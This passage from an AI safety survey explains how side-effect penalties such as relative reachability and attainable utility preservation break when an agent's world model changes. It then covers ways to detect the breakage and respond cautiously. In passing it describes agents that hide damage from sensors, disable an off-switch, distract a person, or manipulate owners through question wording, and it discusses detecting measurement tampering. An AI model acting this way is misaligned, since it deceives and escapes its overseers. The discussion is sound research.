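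Choosing a new λ after each upgrade wouldn't fix this, because uneven splitting also changes the size of one harm's penalty relative to another's. Suppose a rug can be clean or dirty and a vase intact or broken. Dirtying the rug or breaking the vase cuts off two of the four states, for a penalty of 0.5. If a new model distinguishes ten arrangements of flowers in an intact vase, there are 22 states. Breaking the vase now cuts off 20 of them, for a penalty of 0.91, while dirtying the rug cuts off 11, for a penalty of 0.5.

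If the rug is modeled as 100 patches, each either clean or permanently dirty, soiling the first patch rules out every pattern in which it is clean, which is half of all patterns. The penalty is 0.5, the same as for soiling the whole rug under the old model. The penalty for the second patch is 0.25, and for the tenth it is less than 0.001. A robot that has soiled nine patches therefore has almost no reason to spare the other 91.

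Krakovna and colleagues suggest, as future work, giving more weight to states that people value more and learning the weights from human feedback. Weights could also cancel the effect of splitting. If each of the ten new states received a tenth of the old state's weight, the penalty would return to 0.5. But setting those weights would require knowing which old state each new one came from, which is the map de Blanc tried to compute. People giving feedback would also have to recognize the states they were weighting.

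The agent also has to learn which states are reachable. In these experiments, it began by treating every state as unreachable from every other and corrected this record as it moved around. If an upgrade erased the record, any change of state would at first incur the same penalty, 1/|*S*|, whether the robot had stepped left or ruined a rug.

A later proposal also depends on counting. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) proposes rewarding an agent for remaining able to complete an unknown future task, drawn uniformly from all possible goal states. When the agent is compared with a baseline in a deterministic world, this reward creates the same incentives as relative reachability.

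### Preserving the ability to pursue other goals

*Attainable utility preservation* replaces the list of states with a set of goals. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, have the designer supply auxiliary reward functions *R*₁ to *R_N*, which the agent doesn't pursue. Let *Q_i*(*s*, *a*) be the most discounted reward the agent could collect under the *i*th of these if it took action *a* in state *s* and pursued that goal from then on. The agent's reward becomes

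$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a)=R(s,a)-\lambda\,\frac{\sum_i\big|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

where ∅ means doing nothing. The denominator keeps the penalty the same if the designer multiplies all the auxiliary rewards by a constant. Relative reachability is close to a special case, with one goal for each state and only losses penalized.

Turner and colleagues penalize gains as well as losses in an agent's ability to achieve goals. They include gains because an agent that expects someone to switch it off could achieve far more by disabling the switch, and a penalty on losses alone wouldn't discourage that.

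The auxiliary goals don't have to include what the owners want. Spilled paint in a factory gets in the way of any goal that needs a clean floor, so the spill is likely to affect at least one goal in a varied set. For each goal, Turner and colleagues gave every state in their gridworlds a random reward between 0 and 1. About five such goals were enough in the test with the box.

### Turner's argument about impact

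Alex Turner, that work's lead author, argues that this way of thinking about impact does not depend on an ontology. In *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact*, published under his online name, TurnTrout (2019), he proposes that an event has an impact on people when it changes their ability to get what they want. Scrambling stars that nobody can ever reach would change the state of the world enormously without affecting anyone. If the model included those stars, relative reachability would count every state with the old arrangement as lost.

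Turner offers two thought experiments. In the first, a person who doesn't know what anything is made of receives a $20,000 bonus. Turner predicts that it would feel as important to them as to someone who knows about atoms. In the second, a person studies physics, decides that love can't exist because there are only particles, and falls into an ontological crisis. Turner argues that if feelings of impact came from changes to a fixed list of things, the crisis wouldn't affect those feelings. If they come from attainable utility, the person should become very unsure what matters, because the person no longer knows whether anything is worth attaining. Turner recalls a crisis of his own in which he couldn't tell what was a big deal, and says that his sense of what mattered returned to normal when the crisis ended.

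The first experiment takes away the person's knowledge of atoms but leaves them the concept of money. It therefore supports only the weaker claim that impact doesn't depend on the finest level of description, not the claim that it doesn't depend on any level. Turner accepts a condition of this kind, writing that an ontology that treats everything as a single state won't do, but that others are fine if they can represent what the person cares about. A world model that can no longer represent a dirty rug fails this condition for an owner who cares about the rug. The second experiment also implies that judgments of impact become unreliable during a crisis, when designers would most need the penalty to work.

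Kaj Sotala, commenting on the essay, suggested that people recover from a change of worldview because they form concepts as tools for getting what they value, so they can build new ones when the old ones stop helping. For example, American law once gave landowners control of everything above their land. After the invention of the airplane, Congress made the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld this in 1946 because the old rule would have exposed every long flight to countless lawsuits. Turner liked the idea but wondered how people could ask whether a new worldview serves their values if the crisis has left those values undefined. Sotala answered that the deepest values are feelings, such as feeling safe or loved, which survive most crises and depend on patterns in what people sense. For a robot, the nearest equivalent is a penalty on sensor readings, which the robot can avoid by covering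 a stain with a towel.

### The ghosts objection

John Wentworth, who later co-wrote the theorems on natural latents, raised a deeper objection in the comments. An agent's utility depends on variables in its world model, and those variables may match nothing real. For example, a person who believes in ghosts may want them to be happy. An AI could try to preserve the person's ability to make ghosts happy, as the person estimates it, but then merely convincing the person that ghosts are happy would count as success. Or it could try to preserve the ability to make ghosts actually happy, but ghosts don't exist, so it is unclear which actions would do that.

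TurnTrout agreed and added another case. A driver who keeps thinking will realize that the car is heading for a cliff and lower their estimate of what they can attain, so an AI that protects the estimate would have a reason to distract them. He concluded that the formal definitions aren't good enough to be an AI's explicit objective. Attainable utility preservation tries to avoid this problem by penalizing behavior that catastrophically disempowers people. The AI then shouldn't stop people from getting what they want, even though it isn't trying to help them.

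This reply narrows the range of harms the method is meant to prevent, because a robot can ruin a rug without disempowering anyone. One contributor to an online discussion, *best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures*, similarly argued that an AI that is safe only in this sense would still be unsuitable for ordinary jobs such as inventing a better widget, because it could cause any amount of harm short of catastrophe.

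The penalty's own goals can also end up depending on a variable that the agent keeps but no longer uses, which could happen in an agent that never leaves its ontology. If one of the goals is to keep "rug dirty" false and that variable is unused, the goal adds nothing to the penalty.

### Which variables the auxiliary goals use

In the gridworlds, each auxiliary reward was a function of the model's states. When the model changes, designers can either carry the old rewards over or draw new ones at random. Suppose an old reward is given for having a vase in the room, and the new model distinguishes green vases from blue ones. If both colors receive the old reward, every attainable value stays the same. This is a refactoring, and it requires a map from new states to old ones. A new random reward will probably be higher for one color than the other, in which case painting a vase adds to the penalty.

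The four-state rug model can illustrate how much redrawing matters. Suppose that each random goal gives every state a reward between 0 and 1, and that the robot can go to the best state within reach and stay there for a long time. Its attainable reward per step is then close to the largest reward within reach. The largest of *n* such random numbers is *n*/(*n* + 1) on average, so it is 0.8 for four states and 0.67 for the two that remain when the rug is dirty. With many goals, the scaled penalty is about (0.8 − 0.67)/0.8, or 0.17. The same calculation gives the other values in the last column:

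| Model | Relative reachability | Attainable utility, goals redrawn |
|---|---|---|
| Original four states | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| One still-reachable state split into ten | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| One lost state split into ten | 0.85 | 0.28 |

Splitting a reachable state divides the attainable utility penalty by 13, compared with about 3 for relative reachability. The robot has so many other states to choose from that losing two of them hardly affects its best option.

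In the discussion on pessimism, Krakovna warned that with a very detailed model, random goals would mostly reward specific arrangements of air molecules. One remedy is to limit what the agent perceives, so that states differing only in their air molecules look the same to it. But an agent that can't detect air molecules might miss poisonous gas in a room. Krakovna thought designers could instead choose goals that reward a broad sample of things people care about and rely on generalization for the rest. She expected this to be easier than teaching an agent human values in general.

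Daniel Filan was more doubtful. Like Armstrong and Levinstein, he started from the idea that running any important computer program changes the whole future. He found it hard to imagine a penalty that could ignore such changes without a description of the world very close to the one people use to judge it. He suspected that getting this description would take about as much human input as learning people's values, and that designers could then do without the penalty. He called this an impression rather than a belief.

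Matthew Barnett argued in a comment on Turner's essay that slightly wrong auxiliary goals may still produce a useful penalty, even though an agent that maximizes a slightly wrong goal may cause a catastrophe. The gridworld results support him, since random goals worked there. However, the tests' designers had already chosen states that recorded where the box was and little else.

Participants in an online discussion of the method worked out that, for the penalty to be the same in every adequate model, designers would have to define the auxiliary goals over the coarsest description that still separates any two situations people value differently. A version of relative reachability that counts sets of states, such as "any state with a vase", could meet the same condition. Designers can't find that description without knowing what people value. Lindner and colleagues likewise point out that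 designers who use attainable utility or future tasks must still specify which tasks might matter later.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) keeps the form of the penalty but replaces the attainable values with scores from separate evaluators, such as smaller language models. The penalty then depends on what those evaluators can detect.

### A test with learned features

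Random rewards for each state are impractical in a large world because the agent would have to learn about billions of states separately. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, instead drew the auxiliary reward from a learned encoding. They used SafeLife, a game based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbors. The agent earns points for creating or removing certain cells, but nothing for leaving green patterns alone. They measured side effects by how far the green cells ended up from where they would have been without the agent.

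Training had three stages:

1. The agent moved at random for 100,000 steps, and a network called an autoencoder learned to compress the resulting images into a single number.
2. That number became the only auxiliary reward, and a second network spent a million steps learning how much of it the agent could attain.
3. The agent trained on its task for another 3.9 million steps, with the penalty's weight rising slowly.

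The table compares the result with the same training algorithm without a penalty. The schedule was slightly different for some tasks.

| Task | Side effects, relative to no penalty | Task reward, relative to no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Create cells | 28% | higher |
| Create cells among more green patterns | 63% | lower |
| Create cells while others appear at random | 39% | 111% |
| Remove cells | about 75% | similar |

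These are good results for a penalty that contained no information about green cells. But in the three tasks without random growth, a simple penalty on any difference from the starting state prevented side effects at least as well, though it usually reduced reward more.

When Turner and colleagues replaced the autoencoder with a random weighted sum of pixels from a shrunken image, side effects fell by 48% in the task with random growth but only slightly in the others. They also tried autoencoders that output 4, 16 or 64 numbers, with random weighted sums of these numbers as the goals. Agents usually caused more side effects when the autoencoder output more numbers, presumably because the goals were harder to learn. Agents trained with any of these autoencoders still caused fewer side effects than agents trained without a penalty.

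The choice of features thus strongly affected how much the penalty protected. But each agent used one encoding throughout, so these experiments don't test what happens when designers replace one encoding with another. If they retrained the autoencoder, its single number would measure something different, and the network that had learned how much of the old number the agent could attain would no longer match the new one.

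In SafeLife, the designers could have changed the agent's own features without this problem, because the autoencoder worked from shrunken images of the screen while the agent's policy used the game's internal description. This separation resembles keeping a frozen copy of an old model and has a similar drawback, since the agent receives no penalty for harm that doesn't affect the attainable values. Turner and colleagues mention that this may include effects far from the agent.

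### When attainable utility no longer tracks harm

Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman make an objection that would apply even if every auxiliary goal survived the change of model. Designers measure an agent's attainable utility only because, in ordinary situations, an agent that changes it very little also gains little power and causes few side effects. Armstrong and Gorman claim that this link splinters in more general situations, so preserving attainable utility no longer limits power or side effects. They add that one can equally say the concepts of power and side effect stay intact and only their correlation with attainable utility breaks down. They argue for the claim but report no experiment.

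A better world model could break the link for a rug. Suppose the robot learns that it can order a new rug that looks the same as the old one. In the SafeLife paper, Turner and colleagues prove that easily reversible actions have little effect on attainable utility. If the robot can get from the clean state to the dirty one and back with certainty, taking at most *k* steps each way, then for any goal with rewards between 0 and 1 the best attainable totals in the two states differ by at most

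$$\frac{1-\gamma^{k}}{1-\gamma}$$

Suppose replacing the rug takes 10 steps. With γ = 0.996, the value in the earlier gridworlds, the limit on the penalty is then 9.8 out of a possible 250. If the model records only whether a clean rug is on the floor, the limit is the same for an heirloom as for a cheap mat. Before the upgrade, the robot had no way to undo the damage, so the penalty for ruining the heirloom could be much larger. After the upgrade, relative reachability with γ*ᵣ* = 1 would give no penalty, because the robot can still reach every state with a clean rug.

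## Detecting a broken penalty and acting cautiously

After a model change, several versions of a penalty may fit everything people have said, and none of the remedies described so far reliably picks the right one. An agent can still notice that it has several versions and plan so that little depends on which is right. Armstrong favors this approach because he expects human concepts to keep splintering as people learn more. He would rather give an AI a way to handle each transition than define every concept perfectly in advance.

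### Measuring disagreement between candidate penalties

To detect splintering, the agent describes the original training cases in its new features, collects several rewards that fit them, and compares what those rewards imply for its plans. Armstrong gives each candidate reward *r* a weight

$$f(r) = \exp\big(-d(r,R) - c(r)\big)$$

where *d* is its distance from the original reward *R* on the training cases and *c* is its complexity. Let *m*(*r*) be the best expected result the agent could get if it planned for *r* alone. The amount of splintering is then

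$$D = \sum_r f(r)\,m(r) \;-\; m\Big(\sum_r f(r)\,r\Big)$$

The first term is the total the agent would get if it could choose a different plan for each candidate. The second is the best a single plan can do against the weighted mixture. *D* is never negative, and it is zero when one plan is best under every candidate.

The rug is an example, again with invented numbers. Rules A, B and C for "dirty" agree on the training cases but assign penalties of 5, 0 and 0 to a route under the sofa. Suppose this route now takes 8 steps, 3 fewer than the detour, and each rule has a weight of one third. If the detour scores 0, the route scores −2 under rule A and 3 under B or C. A robot that knew the right rule would take the detour under A and the route under B or C, for an average score of 2. With the three penalties averaged, the route has a penalty of 1.67 and scores 1.33, so *D* is 2 − 1.33 = 0.67.

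When the weights add up to 1, *D* is what decision theorists call the value of perfect information, the most steps it would be worth giving up to learn the right rule before acting. So the robot should ask the owners which rule is right if asking sets it back by less than two thirds of a step. If the route saved 6 steps, it would be the better plan under all three rules, so *D* would be zero and the robot would have no reason to ask.

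Armstrong suggests treating a *D* above some threshold as significant splintering. The complexity term needs care, because a candidate that is 10 units more complex than another gets about 1/22,000 as much weight. If the only rule that counted against a plan took a long description in the new model's vocabulary, *D* would be close to zero and the robot would go ahead without asking.

The measure also depends on having the right candidate in the list. In his AXRP interview, Armstrong called this one of the bigger challenges, bigger than choosing among the candidates. He described a classifier that learns from pictures of a zero above another zero, labeled "zero", and a one above another one, labeled "one". People notice two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but any stroke of either digit would also work, so there are hundreds of candidates. Unlabeled pictures narrow them down.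 The distinction between top and bottom is useful if some of these pictures show a zero above a one, but a different distinction is useful if some combine the left half of one digit with the right half of another.

A robot that has seen only spotless or muddy rugs likewise has no reason to distinguish rule A from rule B. It needs to look for candidates using the situations its planner predicts, such as the one under the sofa.

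### Averages and worst cases

Once the robot has the three rules, it needs a way to combine them. If it averages their penalties, the result is 1.67, which is less than the 3 steps saved, so it takes the route under the sofa. If it plans for the worst case, the penalty is 5, which is more than the 3 steps saved, so it takes the detour.

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, explain why averaging is not a cautious rule. Maximizing expected reward over several possible rewards is the same as maximizing their mean, so the agent behaves as if it were certain of the mean. Their own method plans for the worst case. It treats the reward a designer wrote as evidence of what the designer wanted in the environments the designer had in mind. If rewards are weighted sums of features, the probability of the true weights *w* is

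$$P(w \mid \tilde w, \tilde M) \propto \frac{\exp(\beta\, w^{\top}\tilde\phi)}{\tilde Z(w)}\,P(w)$$

Here *w̃* is the weights the designer chose, *M̃* is the training environment, and *φ̃* is the average feature totals that those weights produce there. β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards, and *Z̃* corrects for how well other weights would have done.

In their main example, a robot crosses a grid of dirt and grass to reach a target. The training map has no lava, so the lava entry of *φ̃* is zero, and the designer's choice gives no information about how bad lava is. The robot samples several possible sets of weights and chooses the path ξ with the best worst-case total:

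$$\xi^* = \arg\max_\xi \sum_{s_t\in\xi}\ \min_i\ w_i^{\top}\phi(s_t)$$

On test maps with 5% lava, this robot entered lava less often than one that took the written reward literally. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested a version with no lava feature, in which the robot saw each square as 50 numbers that depended on the terrain. The robot still avoided lava when the designer had fitted the reward directly to those numbers. It did worse when a classifier first sorted every square into dirt, grass or target, because the classifier had to put lava into one of the three. A frozen classifier with categories only for old kinds of dirt could hide a new kind in the same way.

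Armstrong considers his proposal almost the same as inverse reward design, except that he thinks in terms of a known reward over uncertain features instead of an unknown true reward. The difference matters after a model change because inverse reward design works only if the true reward is close to one the robot already considers possible, and a missing feature can prevent this.

A worst-case rule also needs a reference point. The example above sets the detour's score to 0 under every rule. If the route under the sofa is set to 0 instead, the detour scores 2, −3 and −3. Its worst case is now below zero, so the robot goes under the sofa, even though the rules are the same. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared several reference points and got the best results with the average feature values from training. Setting the initial state's score to zero makes the robot tend to stay where it is when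 it is very uncertain. For a side-effect penalty, the baseline is an obvious reference point if the new model still computes it correctly.

Worst-case planning becomes less useful as the number of candidates grows. If each mistaken candidate rules out a random 5% of harmless plans, 86% of harmless plans remain with 3 such candidates, 36% with 20, and 0.6% with 100. If some candidate also rules out doing nothing, the robot may have no acceptable option. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) reports a related trade-off in simulations where a wrong action could kill the agent. The most cautious safeguard rejected almost all actions, so the agent rarely died but earned little reward. With a safeguard that averaged over the possible theories, the agent never died in some settings and died often in others.

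Candidates that are direct opposites cause a different failure. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, gave the example of someone who wants a high bank balance. One candidate is that they always will, and another is that they will want a low balance once the Bitcoin blockchain reaches a certain length. After that point, no outcome is good under both. In the rug example, suppose one candidate assigns a penalty of 5 to a dirty rug and another assigns 5 to a clean one. The worst-case penalty is 5 either way, which brings the total to 13 for the route over the rug and 16 for the detour, so the robot crosses the rug.

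Armstrong replied that conservative mixing is a placeholder, not a full method. He would ignore a sudden reversal unless something in people's behavior hinted at it, and he might simply add a rule against reversals by hand. When Filan pressed him on how an AI would identify such cases, he compared the problem to ordinary induction. He appealed to simplicity and noted that hardly any human values behave this way. This is a reasonable way to filter candidates, but the designers must supply the knowledge of human values it relies on.

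Between the average and the worst case there are smooth versions of the worst case. One combines penalties *p*₁ to *p_n* as

$$\frac{1}{k}\ln\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i e^{k p_i}\Big)$$

which is close to the average for small *k* and close to the largest penalty for large *k*. For penalties of 5, 0 and 0, it gives 2.85 when *k* is 0.4 and 3.91 when *k* is 1, so the robot takes the route in the first case and the detour in the second. Armstrong complains that other cautious methods have parameters that give no guidance on how cautious to be. He proposes that an AI become conservative when its reward splinters and very conservative when it splinters a lot. Designers could do this by making *k* rise with *D*, although they would still have to choose how fast.

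### Penalizing what is unfamiliar

An agent can also be cautious without a list of candidates. Armstrong starts from an AI that learns to tell happy people from sad ones and then replaces people with humanlike robots. No one in the training data was a robot, so the AI had no chance to learn that this matters. He therefore proposes a *feature-preserving* reward, which penalizes situations that were improbable in training. If *Q*(*e*) is the probability of situation *e* under the training model and *R*_τ is the training reward, one version is

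$$R^M_\tau(e) = \big(\max R_\tau - R_\tau(e)\big)\cdot \log Q(e)$$

An agent could use this alone or add a multiple of it to *R*_τ. As written, the formula gives no penalty to a robot that does its job perfectly, however strange the result, because the first factor is zero whenever the training reward is at its maximum. The simpler sum *R*_τ + α log *Q*(*e*) avoids this flaw.

Armstrong thinks such a reward is almost certainly too restrictive to use. If time is one of the features, every moment after training has a probability of zero. People who differ from everyone in the training data would also count as something to avoid. He suggests adding more good and bad examples, and letting chosen features vary beyond their training range or separately from one another. Designers could let time continue past the training period, or let a medical AI treat brain activity separately from digestion,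 though the two occur together in healthy people. He warns that each such freedom adds ways for things to go wrong.

The reward also depends on how finely the model divides situations. Suppose the rug was clean on 98% of training evenings and dirty on the rest. With natural logarithms and α equal to 1, a clean rug has a penalty of 0.02 and a dirty one 3.91. The difference of 3.89 is enough to keep the robot from dirtying the rug to save 3 steps. Suppose a new model then distinguishes ten equally common patterns that vacuuming leaves in a clean rug. Each has a probability of 9.8%, so the penalty for a clean rug rises to 2.32 and the difference falls to 1.59, which is too small to stop the robot from crossing the rug. Armstrong suggests grouping similar situations, but someone then has to decide which ones are similar.

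Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, penalize unfamiliar situations without using the features of any particular world model. True rewards in their setup lie between 0 and 1, but their agent's prior allows for a reward as low as −*L*, a large loss that never occurs. After a long run of good rewards, the agent has little to gain from trying anything new and could lose a lot. If its best plan has a predicted value of −1 or less, a trusted mentor takes over. The mentor also takes over at random times to teach the agent strategies it might otherwise miss. The probability of a random takeover is 10% at step 1,000 and 1% at step 1,000,000.

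The theorems concern an idealized agent based on AIXI, which no computer can run exactly. They show that the agent eventually does about as well as its best mentor, or better, at almost all times. They also show that when the agent acts on its own plan, it is never the first to cause an event that a sufficiently short program could recognize from the history of actions, observations and rewards. Such a program reads that history directly, so it still works after the world model is replaced. However, a short program may be unable to recognize dirt that no sensor registers. The guarantee also stops covering an event once a mentor has caused it, so if a mentor muddies a rug even once during a demonstration, muddy rugs are no longer covered.

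Some designers will want an agent that is not cautious about new states. Zhu (2025), in *When a Reinforcement Learning Agent Encounters Unknown Unknowns*, gives a newly discovered state the average value of the states the agent already knows, and proves that the agent still learns efficiently. This suits an agent that starts afresh in each episode, but a household robot using this method would treat an heirloom rug as an average floor and couldn't undo any damage to it.

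### Questions after a model change

An agent that hands a decision to a person needs to know when to ask and what to ask. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) have an agent ask a mentor whenever its situation is too unlike those it already knows. They prove that both the agent's total shortfall compared with the mentor and the number of questions grow more slowly than the number of steps, even if some mistakes are permanent. *When to ASK* (2026) similarly has an agent consult a language model when the agent is highly uncertain.

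The proof by Plaut and colleagues assumes a measure of distance between situations, which a model change can alter. If the measure leaves out the floor under the sofa, the robot has no reason to ask about mud there. But a measure that includes every patch of the rug has so many dimensions that the guarantee becomes weak. Their bound on the shortfall grows as *T* to the power (2*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 2), where *T* is the number of steps and *n* is the number of dimensions. Ignoring constants, a million steps give a bound of about 32,000 for one dimension and about 934,000 for 100.

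Armstrong would have the AI ask questions when its reward splinters, choosing ones that distinguish between candidates that fit well but call for different plans. In the rug example, that means asking about a stain under the sofa. Asking about one dirty patch in plain view would separate rule B from the other two but wouldn't change the decision. If the owners objected to the patch, rules A and C would remain, and their average penalty of 2.5 is still less than the 3 steps saved.

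Before deployment, designers can choose features that people understand for such questions. After a model change, the robot may have only variables that its owners don't know. A question like "May eight patches reach a soil level of 0.9?" would mean nothing to them. The robot could show them a picture of the predicted result instead, but they would see a tidy room with a sofa in it and approve. The picture would need to show the floor under the sofa. For slow chemical damage, there may be no picture that helps.

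Armstrong proposes a check on such translations. Designers interpret one of the AI's own features in human terms and write examples that do and don't fit the interpretation. They use these examples only to confirm that the feature matches the interpretation in training. If the two later diverge, the AI reports a failure of interpretation, and the designers know that their questions may no longer mean what they intended.

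The wording of a question can also determine the answer. Owners may refuse if the robot asks to leave mud under the sofa but agree if it asks about dust that nobody will see. Armstrong points out that an AI able to predict both answers is in effect choosing its own reward when it chooses the question. He suggests giving the AI examples of manipulative and honest questions, but expects this to fail eventually, because a capable enough AI could predict and influence those judgments too. In the AXRP interview, he described asking people as a stopgap for current systems.

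Armstrong distinguishes preferences that people have but haven't expressed in enough detail from preferences that are undefined. If the owners know that they want the whole rug clean, one question about the sofa is enough to find out. If they have no view, and their answer depends on whether the robot mentions mud or dust, more questions won't reveal one. The agent then needs some way to resolve the ambiguity, such as a cautious mixture of the candidates. If it instead assumes that the owners have a view, it will confidently adopt a rule based on whichever wording it used first.

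Caution can't fully replace information from people. Armstrong makes this point about two scenes that Krakovna and colleagues use to test side-effect penalties. In one, the agent should lift the vase off the conveyor belt before it falls. In the other, the belt carries sushi to a diner, and the agent should leave it alone. In both scenes an object moves along a belt toward its destruction, so a penalty that depends only on this structure must treat them alike, whatever baseline it uses. Armstrong thinks an AI could learn the difference from enough examples, because diners commonly eat sushi and people don't commonly smash vases. But it would be learning what the objects mean to people, and a measure of uncertainty doesn't contain that information.

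### Tests of concept extrapolation

Armstrong calls the task of carrying a concept safely into new situations *concept extrapolation*. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues tested it in a simple platform game (*CoinRun*, 2023). During training on 100,000 levels, the coin was always at the right-hand end, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward. In the test levels, the coin was in a random place and the agent received no reward information.

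An agent with ordinary training got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels. A simple program that only moved and jumped to the right got it in 55.50%, so the trained agent was mostly collecting coins by accident. The researchers' Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation (ACE) then used images from 50 unrewarded test levels to produce two candidate rewards, one for each goal. An agent that maximized the average of the two got the coin in 65.42% of levels. The share rose to 71.70% when a person chose between two pictures, one for each candidate, and the agent trained on the chosen reward.

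This experiment supports generating candidates and asking a single well-chosen question. It provides less evidence about caution because its goals were usually compatible, which is when averaging works well. An agent can usually go right and also get the coin, but a robot can't cross a rug and also keep it clean. The experiment also covers only one of the two causes of splintering that Holtman distinguishes, since the agent's surroundings changed but its input format stayed the same.

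*ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, a later paper by Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), describes how the method works. The method trains several classifiers that must all fit the labeled data. On new, unlabeled data, it finds the items on which the classifiers already disagree most and trains them to disagree there more confidently. The method does not push them to disagree on the other items. An earlier method, DivDis, from Lee's *Diversify and Disambiguate*, also learns classifiers that disagree on new data, then uses a few labels to choose one.

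One test used photographs of land birds and water birds, most of them in front of the matching background. The table gives each method's accuracy in identifying the birds. The second column gives the accuracy for the combination of bird and background on which each method was least accurate. The researchers used labeled test data to match the classifiers with the concepts.

| Method | Average accuracy | Accuracy on the worst group |
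|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.7% | 51.1% |
| ACE, assuming at least 10% disagreement | 88.9% | 53.9% |
| DivDis | 91.0% | 67.7% |
| ACE, assuming at least 50% disagreement | 92.8% | 70.9% |

The two rows for ACE show its main weakness, which is that it needs an estimate of how often the concepts disagree in the new data. Across six other tests, it did poorly when the assumed rate was higher than the true one. A designer would have to guess how often rules A, B and C will disagree in a house before the robot has worked there. Daniels and colleagues suggest trying several rates and watching for a rise in the loss on held-out data, but they call their threshold for such a rise somewhat ad hoc. The classifiers may also disagree because of irrelevant features, which would add mistaken candidates to a worst-case rule.

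The test closest to a broken penalty involved tampering. A language model had to distinguish cases where an outcome was good from cases where someone had altered the measurements to make it look good, as when the robot hides a stain under a towel. On a task about a diamond in a vault, ACE came within one percentage point of the best method's AUC. On a second task, based on stories, it clearly beat the simpler methods but not the best one. Unlike the methods made for this problem, ACE used no measurements from the cases where tampering was possible. These results are encouraging for detection, but the tests included no planner searching for cases that every classifier would miss.

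*Unraveling the key components of OOD generalization via diversification* found that increasing the number of candidate hypotheses doesn't remove the main pitfalls of these methods. It also found that the best learning algorithm depends on the unlabeled data, and that using the second-best one lowered accuracy by up to 20 percentage points. But generating candidates now takes less computation. *DIVERSE* (Eerlings, Zoomers and colleagues, 2026) adds small adjustable layers to a trained image classifier and searches their settings for versions that are about as accurate but make different predictions, without retraining the network. None of these studies replaced an agent's world model and then checked whether the agent noticed that a side-effect penalty had splintered.

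### Harms that no candidate covers

In his exchange with Armstrong, Holtman raised a more general objection. He thinks measures of uncertainty are great for suppressing many kinds of failure but will disappoint anyone who expects them to catch every unknown danger.

In the rug example, using several candidate rules gives much less protection if they make the same mistakes. Suppose three rules each independently miss 1 in 100 of the routes that cause damage, and the robot plans for the worst case. A damaging route has a one-in-a-million chance of passing all three, so a planner that compares 1,000 damaging routes has only a 0.1% chance of finding one that passes. But if all three rules also miss the same 1 in 200 damaging routes, the planner can expect to find about five. Rules A, B and C have a shared blind spot like this because they all measure soil. If a cleaning spray will make the fibers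 fall apart within a year, all three assign a penalty of zero, and *D* is also zero.

Better learning algorithms would not remove the problem. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) considers an idealized predictor that does at least as well as any practical one. If even this predictor makes the same mistake as an ordinary classifier, the fault lies in the data or the assumptions. Even an ideal learner would have no basis for choosing between "soil" and "any damage to the rug" if soil had caused all the rug damage it had seen. But it could keep both possibilities open, which a robot with only rules A, B and C can't do.

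Armstrong replied to Holtman that he was thinking more about how to automate handling such situations. Detection would be part of that process, and it would be a matter of degree instead of a yes or no. This answers the objection for the route under the sofa, where the candidates disagree and a higher *D* can make the robot more careful. The objection still holds for the cleaning spray, because the measured degree of splintering there is zero.
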